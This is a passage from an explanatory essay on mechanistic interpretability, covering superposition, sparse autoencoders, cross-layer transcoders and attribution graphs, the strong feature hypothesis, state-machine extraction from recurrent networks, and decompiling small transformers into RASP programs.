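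Like sparsity, this only helps if engineers choose it before training. It also becomes unwieldy with more layers. With two bilinear layers in a row, the output depends on products of four inputs, and with three, on products of eight. 768 inputs form about 295,000 different pairs, but more than 14 billion different groups of four.

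## Dividing the network's activity into features

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) concludes that researchers have to understand a network's activations before its weights, because most weights connect one activation to another. Olah compares interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the names its programmers used. The weights correspond to the instructions, the network's architecture to the processor that runs them, and the activations to the memory they act on.

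An engineer can learn almost nothing from an instruction like y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. They have to work out which parts of memory form one variable, and then what each variable means. According to Olah, dividing a network's activations into parts that people can understand separately is the same task, and arguably the central one in interpretability.

Each feature must make sense on its own because there are too many combinations to study. Suppose a layer represents 100 features, each either present or absent. They can occur in about 10³⁰ combinations, but a reader who can understand each feature separately needs only 100 explanations.

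Olah thinks modules, or blocks of a network with separate jobs, are helpful but aren't what makes understanding possible. He disagrees with people who think modularity matters more than features and that a network would make sense if we could split it into such blocks. A program written as one enormous function is hard to follow, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far worse, because nobody could interpret even a single line. He adds that features would themselves be the most fine-grained modules, since each weight would connect two things with known meanings.

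The analogy shows why variables would be useful, but it doesn't show that networks have them. A compiled program has variables because programmers put them there, and nobody did this for a neural network.

### Neurons and superposition

Neurons are the obvious candidates for variables. Processors handle memory in bytes, which encourages programmers to keep one thing in each byte. Olah suggests that activation functions affect networks in a similar way. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it matters which quantities line up with the neurons. If two neurons have totals of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the totals become about 1.41 and 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Olah calls the favoured axes of such a layer a privileged basis.

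Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition. For example, two neurons can store three features, A, B and C, if the features have directions at 120 degrees to each other:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer stores the sum of the directions of all the features present. We read a feature back by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

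| Features present | Stored numbers | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the readings for B and C should be 0 but are −0.5. A ReLU can remove this error, called interference, by setting negative readings to zero. But it can't correct the second row, where interference halves the readings for A and B, or the third, where the three directions cancel.

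Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, only about one in twenty of the inputs with any feature has more than one. If each is present on half of inputs, that share rises to more than half.

The first neuron's value is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it responds to all three. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, so any two features interfere much less than they do here. But the layer also has many more features, and small errors can add up.

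The term "feature" is hard to define precisely. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation divides, and also suggests that they are whatever would get its own neuron if the network had enough neurons. Both definitions assume that such units exist. He also considers defining a feature as a property of the input that people can name, but this would exclude anything a network detects that people don't understand. Defining it as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures, such as "car or cat".

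### Sparse autoencoders

We chose the three directions in the example, but researchers studying a trained network have to find its directions from the activations alone. The same activations fit many combinations of features. For instance, (1, 0) could be one unit of A, or two units of A plus one each of B and C, because equal amounts of all three cancel.

A sparse autoencoder settles this by preferring combinations with little activity. It is a small network that learns to copy activations through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. For a list of activations x, it computes

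f = max(0, W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·f + b_dec

and training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|f_i|

Here f lists how active each feature is, the columns of W_dec are the features' directions, and x̂ is the copy. The first term of L penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Both combinations in the example copy (1, 0) perfectly, but the first has a total activity of 1 and the second has 4, so the penalty favours A alone. (The directions must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the activities smaller.)

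The penalty also introduces errors. If the autoencoder uses only A, with activity f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the autoencoder gives A an activity of 0.95 instead of 1.

Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to decades of work on sparse coding and date their use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having a language model do so.

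A more serious problem is feature splitting, in which the autoencoder learns many narrow features in place of a general one. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an example in the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. A network might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with spare capacity could instead learn nine features, one for each combination.

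If "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions of length 1, copying a red circle with both features takes a total activity of 2. A single "red circle" feature that points halfway between them takes only about 1.41, so the autoencoder can lower its loss by learning the narrower feature.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found feature splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, they found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and the features became less general as they allowed for more of them. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases that narrower features cover, which results in features like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

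### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but not how the network computed it. A feature before an MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect varies with the input.

Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP's neurons with a wide, sparse imitation, so fixed weights connect the features in one layer to those in the next. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

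a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ · a_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists the features' activities, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimises the squared error at every layer plus a penalty, λ·Σ tanh(c·‖W_dec,i‖·a_i), where c is a constant and W_dec,i contains all of feature i's output weights. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features, which should reduce the shrinkage that affects ordinary sparse autoencoders.

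The features write to several layers because networks often carry the same information through many of them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in the first layer.

The shorter path is easier to read, but it may misrepresent the network. In the version with separate transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version lacks this loop. If the original network has one, the cross-layer transcoder gets the right output by a different mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues cite this kind of risk as a reason to divide a network's weights into parameter components instead.

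The imitations were also far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had a normalised error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest for Haiku had an error of about 21.7%, with an average of 235. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs in the research model with transcoders, its most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the cases. They tested only cases in which the original model's most likely token was correct but had a probability below 80%, so easy predictions didn't inflate the result.

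### Tracing one answer

Because the replacement so often gives a different answer from the original model, researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's to the replacement as a fixed error term. They also hold the attention patterns (the share of attention each head gives to each position) and the layer normalisation divisors at their values from that run. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but only because the researchers added the error terms.

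An attribution graph shows how the parts of this corrected version influence each other. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation fixed, the strength of the connection from a feature s to a later feature t is a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight includes every direct route from s to t, whether through the residual stream or attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its total before the threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from a "Texas" feature with activity 2 and weight 0.6, a "say a capital" feature with activity 1.5 and weight 0.4, and an error term that contributes −0.1. The total for "say Austin" is (2 × 0.6) + (1.5 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 1.7, and most of it comes from "Texas".

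Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and arrange them in a matrix A. A² then contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

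B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, but often leaves hundreds. The researchers then group similar features by hand, which also helps with feature splitting.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku's completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continues with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas.

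The graph shows evidence of both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". Other connections run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing "Texas".

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

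These experiments are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, but some of the agreement with the graph was guaranteed. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the direct effect of one feature on another follows from the same fixed weights used to draw the graph. The later effects, especially on the model's answer, are the real tests. The researchers also had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that setting them to zero is often not enough because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

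### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from the successes, and even in those cases they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

One reason is the error terms, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues measure their effect with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a reader can trace back to the prompt without passing through an error term. If every node in a three-step chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from errors, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or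 about 0.73.

For one prompt that the research model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer scored nearly as high on completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 on replacement. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware that was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

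Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap in the explanation. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this answer to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that an attention head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues found many such examples, and describe their graphs as essentially useless in those cases.

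The graphs also show only active features, but inactive ones can matter just as much. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers noticed this only by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

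To check the graphs more broadly, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graphs. They also disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew over further layers. Larger transcoders were no more faithful on this test and may have been slightly worse, so adding features may not make the mechanism more accurate even when it makes the copy more accurate.

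### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph describes the network's computation on a single prompt, because its attention patterns and error terms come from that prompt. This falls well short of Olah's goal of giving every weight a meaning that holds for all inputs.

Transcoders have fixed weights between features, but interference makes them hard to read. Millions of features share the residual stream, so there are weights even between features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out irrelevant weights by multiplying each weight V_ij by E[a_i·a_j]/E[a_j], where a_i and a_j are the activities of the source and target features and E is the average over many texts. This made more of the strong connections interpretable. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the product a_i·a_j is always zero, so the filter removes a connection that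 matters.

Researchers had more success when they studied only sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, and most of the connections between features made sense. For example, "6 + 9" features, which respond to numbers ending in those digits, promote answers that end in 5. The researchers had mislabelled features when they relied on passages of ordinary text, mistaking a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. Few other subjects allow researchers to check a label against every possible case.

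### Work since the first graphs

Later work has made the method easier to use and extended it to other kinds of model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for building graphs of models with public weights. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders. In one demonstration, training a transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, took 17 hours on a single machine with eight processors. The library's graphs for that model and GPT-2 have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those for the "telephone" graph, but the models and prompts are different, so the comparison isn't good evidence that the method has improved.

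*DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to an image generator and simultaneously replaces all 32 MLPs it studies. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two kinds of transcoder in an image classifier. They were about equally accurate, and both got worse when they had to replace every layer for every part of the image. The advantage of cross-layer transcoders in that model was that they showed how layers contribute to one another.

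*Circuit-Diff* (2026) shows that changing one fact in a language model's weights can make its transcoder outdated. When the old transcoder was used on prompts about that fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about related facts, neither changed much. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations over general text did not restore the replacement score. Researchers looking only at completeness could easily have missed the problem, because the error terms filled in most of what the transcoder no longer captured.

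### Whether a network consists of features

Smith argues that the error terms may not consist of undiscovered features. Smith accepts the considerable evidence that networks represent many things as directions in the space of their activations. But it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way, or that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. A full catalogue of features would be a full description of the network only if both were true. The strong feature hypothesis is Smith's name for the view that both are true.

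The hypothesis matters because some plans for AI safety depend on it. Testing a model on many examples can't show that it will never lie. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, hopes that researchers could go through a complete set of features one by one and so cover, in some sense, all of a model's behaviour. He calls this idea vague and highly speculative. If networks can do things without having features for them, this check could miss dangerous behaviour even with a complete list.

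One of Smith's objections is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it isn't clear whether a network should have separate features for them or treat one as a variation of the other. A catalogue of features can keep getting more detailed, until it has one entry for every text in the training data, without explaining any more about how the network works.

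Olah's partial answer to the problem of endless catalogues is that features often form families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular token in a particular language. A large database is understandable if it has a clear structure, and he hopes the same is true of millions of features. In the example of the coloured shapes, someone who noticed that the nine features formed a grid could recover the three colours and three shapes. But Olah's best evidence for families comes from vision models, and he says superposition has made similar structure harder to find in language models.

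Another objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess player who pictures the board still has to decide on a move. If they looked up a stored rule for moving the knight, they would need a way to apply it, and if that were another stored rule, they would need a way to apply that one too. At some point, the system must behave according to a rule without looking one up. Smith also points to the chess program AlphaZero, which may prefer a move because of the combined results of searching many possible continuations, and there may be no activation that represents the reason.

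This shows that knowledge without features is possible, but not how common it is in language models. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search of this kind in a language model's weights. But a model could also follow rules through a collection of smaller mechanisms. Haiku seems to add numbers by combining several rough methods, such as estimating the size of the answer and finding its last digit. These methods have recognisable features, so a skill that lacks a single feature of its own can still be described in terms of features.

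Smith also objects to giving features fixed labels, because a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part is irrelevant to finding the capital. Attribution graphs partly meet this objection because they show what a feature does on a particular prompt, but for the same reason the researchers can't simply reuse their labels and groups on other prompts.

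Commenters on Smith's essay discussed what would count as evidence against the strong feature hypothesis. One suggestion was a mechanism that clearly does something useful but is hard to describe in terms of directions, and a commenter asked whether MLPs are already an example. Transcoders can imitate much of what an MLP does using features, which is evidence that MLPs are not an example, but the remaining errors could come from missing features or from something that isn't a feature. Some researchers have also found values that seem to need more than one direction. Supporters could include these by broadening the definition of a feature, but Smith warns that a vaguer hypothesis is harder to test.

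Searching for features can still be useful, and Smith was working on sparse autoencoders while writing the essay. If researchers find a feature for deception and show that it affects a model's answers, they have learned something important whether or not the strong hypothesis is true. But failing to find such a feature doesn't show that the model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that if their own method found no problems, that would be only very modest evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

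Even a feature with its own direction can be impossible to understand alone. Smith imagines a network that repeats an operation and counts the repetitions, like a loop in a computer program. The count might have a clear direction in the network's activations, but it wouldn't correspond to anything in the input or output text. A researcher who read the passages where this feature was most active would probably find nothing in common among them. The researcher could recognise it as a counter only by knowing the procedure that uses it.

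## Rewriting the network as a program or a state machine

A counter inside a network makes sense only as part of a procedure, and programs are the usual way to write procedures down. A program's variables have names, so a reader who sees "carry" or "count" knows what the value is for. People can run the program without the network, check it line by line, and change a line to see what happens. A program can also handle inputs of any length, because the same instruction can apply to every position.

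A program can describe some computations more simply than a circuit can. Consider a network that copies a list of numbers with no repeats. To choose the next number, it has to look up the last number it wrote, which could be at any position in the original list. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) points out that a circuit for this task would connect the answer to every position, and that a circuit generally applies to inputs of one length. A program needs only one instruction: find the last number written in the original list and copy the one after it.

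Anyone can write a program that copies a list without looking at a network. The program describes a network only if the network copies lists in the same way, and extraction methods differ in how well they show that it does.

### States and transitions

The oldest of these methods produce state machines. A state machine, or finite automaton, has a finite set of states, one of which is the start, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and input symbol. Some states are marked as accepting, and the machine accepts a string if it ends in one of them. This machine accepts strings with an odd number of ones:

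| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

On the string 1011, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays there, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it accepts the string. Four transition rules are enough for strings of any length.

Recurrent networks, which were common in language processing before transformers, also read one symbol at a time. After each symbol, they compute a new list of numbers, the state vector, from the old one and the symbol: h_new = g(h, x). The small XOR network becomes a recurrent parity network if we feed its output back in as one of its inputs:

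h_new = max(0, h + x) − 2·max(0, h + x − 1)

h starts at 0 and is 0 after an even number of ones and 1 after an odd number, matching the two states in the table.

Trained networks are rarely so exact. Suppose training had produced a weight of −1.9 instead of −2. Each 1 in the input then changes h to 1 − 0.9h, so a string of ones gives 1, 0.1, 0.91, 0.18, 0.84 and so on. The values for "even" and "odd" slowly approach each other. If we count anything above 0.5 as odd, the two-state machine correctly describes the network's answers for every string with up to 29 ones. The description first fails at 30 ones, where the network classifies an even count as odd.

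### Extracting a state machine

To extract a state machine from a network, researchers must decide which state vectors count as the same state. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes how Omlin and Giles, in 1996, divided the range of each number in the state vector into equal intervals, treated each resulting box as a possible state, and followed the network from box to box. Other researchers grouped the vectors with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

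Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with 8 numbers in the state vector. Dividing each number's range into two intervals gives 256 boxes, but with 50 numbers it gives about 10¹⁵. Researchers also had to choose the intervals or the number of clusters in advance, and they usually tried several settings before picking the best machine. The states therefore depend partly on the observer's choices, which was John Kolen's objection to the whole approach.

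Weiss and colleagues instead derived the states from the network's outputs. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a state machine through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a given string. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine matches the network and, if it doesn't, returns a string on which they differ.

For parity, L* starts with the empty string, 0 and 1. The network rejects the empty string and 0 but accepts 1, so 1 must lead to a second state. L* then tries 10 and 11. The network accepts 10, as it did 1, and rejects 11, as it did the empty string. Every transition now has a destination, and L* proposes the two-state machine after five membership queries.

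Five strings can't show that the machine is right about the infinitely many others, so Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries using a rough map of the network's state vectors. The map begins with very few regions, and a search steps through the map and the proposed machine in parallel. When the map and the machine disagree about a string, the researchers run it through the network. If the machine was wrong, L* uses the string to correct it. If the map was wrong, the method splits one of its regions. Every state in the final machine is therefore justified by some actual input. The search can still stop while differences remain, so it doesn't prove that the machine and the network are equivalent.

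The method recovered each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. With a limit of 30 seconds, it recovered the exact language in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages. On some of the same networks, dividing the state vectors into intervals often produced machines with more than 60,000 states in 1,000 seconds, and these machines covered almost no strings of length 1,000.

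The search also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Weiss and colleagues couldn't extract a useful machine from this network. L* produced one with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspect that no small machine could represent what the network had learned.

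A second experiment shows a limit of describing a network as a finite state machine. The researchers trained networks to recognise balanced brackets, and every machine that L* proposed was correct only up to some depth of nesting. Each counterexample extended the next machine by one level. No finite machine can handle every depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open brackets. The search eventually found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had been right on all of its roughly 44,600 training strings.

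The final machine matches the network's outputs, but its states don't have to match anything inside the network. L* always proposes the smallest machine that fits the outputs collected so far, so a network that solved the task in a roundabout way would yield the same machine as one that solved it directly.

### From states to variables

State machines also become large when a network has to store numbers. Two whole numbers between 0 and 99 have 10,000 possible combinations, and each combination needs its own state, while a program needs only two variables.

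*Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Liao, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, describes MIPS, a method that converts recurrent networks into Python programs. MIPS first searches for a simple network that can do the task. Because different weights can produce the same output, it then changes the coordinates of the state vector to simplify the weights without affecting the output. Next, it looks for whole numbers or bits in the simplified states. Once it finds them, it can fit exact formulas for the next state and the output and write them as code.

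In a network that adds two binary numbers, the state vectors form four clusters. At each position, the network adds two bits and a carry, so the total is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which is 00, 01, 10 or 11 in binary. The four clusters correspond to these four combinations of a carry bit and an output bit. The extracted program is the ripple adder that engineers use in simple circuits, with a variable for the carry. A state machine with four numbered states would compute the same sums, but a reader would have to work out that the states encode a carry.

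MIPS succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks. Liao also used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write programs for the tasks. Such a program may solve its task perfectly, but it is not evidence about the network, because GPT-4 Turbo was not given the network's weights.

### A programming language for transformers

Transformers process all positions in parallel instead of carrying a state from one symbol to the next. Each layer can gather information from many positions at once, so a program that loops over symbols matches their structure poorly. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a more suitable language, RASP, in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021).

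RASP works with lists that have one value for each position in the input, and *Tracr* (2023) explains how its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer:

- An element-wise operation changes each value separately, as an MLP does. Multiplying the positions in "hello" by 3 gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12].
- A select operation compares every pair of positions and records which ones meet a condition, such as "the other position comes before mine". The resulting table corresponds to an attention pattern.
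- An aggregate operation averages the selected values. With the values [10, 20, 30], a position that selects only the first gets 10, and a position that selects the first two gets 15.

To reverse a word, for example, each position selects the position equally far from the other end and aggregates its letter. In "hey", the first position selects the last and gets "y", the middle position selects itself, and the last gets "h".

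These correspondences show that a transformer could run RASP programs, but training might lead it to a different solution. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), RASP's designers compared their programs with the attention patterns of transformers trained on the same tasks. The patterns matched to varying degrees, and only partly for reversal.

*Tracr* introduced software that compiles programs into weights. A forum post, *Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, proposes using it to generate many pairs of programs and weights, from which another model could learn to translate weights back into programs. However, compiled weights follow a program by construction, so decompiling them successfully doesn't show that ordinary trained weights contain programs.

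### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang and colleagues start from ordinary trained weights and rewrite the whole network as a program, before they know whether a short version exists. Their dialect, D-RASP, begins with two variables. *Token* records which symbol is at each position and *pos* records the position, both as lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Select becomes a score for each pair of positions:

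score(i, s) = v_q(i)ᵀ · A · v_k(s)

Here v_q(i) is a variable at the position that receives information, v_k(s) is a variable at a position it might attend to, and A is a table of numbers. Aggregate then uses these scores to average values, as an attention head does.

If both variables are *token*, each row and column of A stands for a known symbol, so an entry shows how strongly one symbol attends to another. The researchers obtain A by multiplying the head's query and key weights with the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. The product has no rows or columns for the network's internal channels, so it avoids the unknown connections and arbitrary scaling that make raw weights hard to read.

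Layer normalisation is the only obstacle to an exact translation. It divides each list by its standard deviation, which varies with the input, so the contributions of different parts no longer add up in a fixed way. The researchers replace the varying divisor with a trained constant:

(x − mean) / √(variance + ε) · γ + β → (x − mean) · γ′ + β

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing in a network, a D-RASP program exists with exactly the same outputs. In practice the replacement is approximate, and they accept it if it preserves enough of the network's answers.

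The exact program can be enormous. In a network with four heads in each layer, every head adds a new version of each existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and splitting up the MLP doubles that. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000 over the first three layers. The four heads in the fourth layer then each compare every variable with itself and every other variable, which takes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines. The complete program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a single-layer network.

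The next step, causal pruning, removes whatever the answers don't depend on. For each connection, the method trains a gate that either passes on the real value or replaces it with a constant. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original network plus a penalty on the number of open gates. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, then longer paths through the network, and finally individual pairs of queries and keys.

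The researchers then try to replace the remaining tables and functions with simple ones from a library of primitives. One table makes each position attend to matching symbols, and another makes it attend to the previous position. A function called "harden" puts a 1 at the largest entry of a list and zeros elsewhere. If no primitive works for a table, the method pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers. For an unexplained MLP, researchers have to look at sample inputs and their outputs.

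A program counts as faithful if it gives the same answer as the network on at least 90% of inputs. If a task has several output symbols, all of them must match. The researchers vary the penalty to produce many programs and keep the shortest faithful one. Unlike L*, this procedure tests parts of the network as well as its answers, because each line left after pruning comes from particular heads and MLPs.

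### The most frequent character

One of the tasks was to find the most frequent character in a string. The 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program both shrank to the same three lines:

1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)

For the string "a b b a b", the network receives seven tokens: a start marker, the five letters and a separator, after which it must answer. The first line has no selector, so the separator attends equally to all seven tokens. The average is 2/7 for a, 3/7 for b, and 1/7 each for the start marker and the separator. The second line uses the share of each letter as the score for answering with that letter and ignores the other two tokens. The third line multiplies the scores by 10,000 before turning them into probabilities, so b gets almost all of the probability.

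A person can check this program in a minute and see that it works for any length. Ten networks of the one-layer design, trained from different random starting points, had seven different graphs after pruning but the same program, because the program doesn't specify which head does the averaging.

But the program is right on practically every test string, while the one-layer network it describes was right on 98.4% of strings with 101 to 150 characters. The program gives the rule the network follows but leaves out the network's mistakes. A reader can still use the program to guess where those mistakes are, probably in long strings with a small lead, because a lead of one occurrence in a string of 150 characters changes the shares by less than 1%.

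Another extracted program checks brackets nested up to four deep, written as "a" for opening and "b" for closing. Attention yields averages rather than counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so the network can use the marker's share of the tokens as a unit. After "a a b", the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The share of "a" exceeds the share of "b" by one unit, so one bracket is open. The program allows another "a" if this difference is less than four units, allows "b" if it is above zero, and allows the string to end if it is zero.

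A state machine with one state for each depth from 0 to 4 would give the same answers. But it would suggest that the network updates a depth as it reads, whereas the program shows that the network calculates the depth from scratch at every position.

Some extracted programs are harder to read. Primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections onto outputs and 19% of the MLP operations. The sorting program contains an MLP that the researchers could explain only by studying examples of what it does. Replacing parts with primitives also made two other programs less faithful. The match fell from 92% to 80% for a program that solves three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for one that counts from one number to another, so neither readable version would pass the 90% test.

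### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The tasks were 11 algorithmic problems, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task, they selected the network that did best on the longer inputs.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
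|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic problems | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

LaCoCo Lab's *Decompiling Transformers*, the project page for this research, describes the results as universal algorithms that don't depend on input length. The programs apply to inputs of any length, but the researchers compared them with the networks only on inputs of up to 150 symbols.

The researchers expected the pattern in the table because earlier work had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with short RASP programs. On this view, a network that fails on longer inputs has learned a collection of shortcuts, so extraction fails because there is no short program to find, not because the method is faulty. Two other findings give this view some support. Most of the networks they couldn't decompile stayed complicated after pruning, even when they kept the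 original layer normalisation. Two networks that could be decompiled by the end of training also went through a long earlier phase in which they couldn't be.

Another possible explanation for the results is that the method finds programs only when they are simple in its own terms, with few connections and a constant in place of the normalisation. Five of the networks trained on formal languages were right on every long test string but couldn't be decompiled. One of the five had learned brackets nested up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. Changing the 4 to a 3 in the bracket program above would be enough to handle this case. The network may compute the answer in some other way, but the failed extraction doesn't show how.

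Repeating the training from ten random starting points for each of the eight algorithmic tasks weakened the link between generalisation and decompilation in both directions. On the task of copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols appears twice, all ten networks generalised, but the method could decompile only seven. On the interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalised by the researchers' standard, yet the method decompiled two.

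Huang and colleagues also took six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, and looked for programs that matched them only on the short inputs. Under this looser requirement, three of the networks became decompilable and three did not, so a network can do a task almost perfectly over some range without yielding a short program for that range. The researchers accept that their method may miss a short program that exists, though they think this is uncommon, so a successful extraction is much stronger evidence than a failed one.

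Parity was one of the three algorithmic failures. A two-state machine solves the task completely, but the transformer got 94% of strings right at the lengths it was trained on and 63% at the longest. A rule that is short for a machine reading one symbol at a time may have no short form in RASP, so how simple a task looks depends on the language used to describe it.

### Networks built to be read as code

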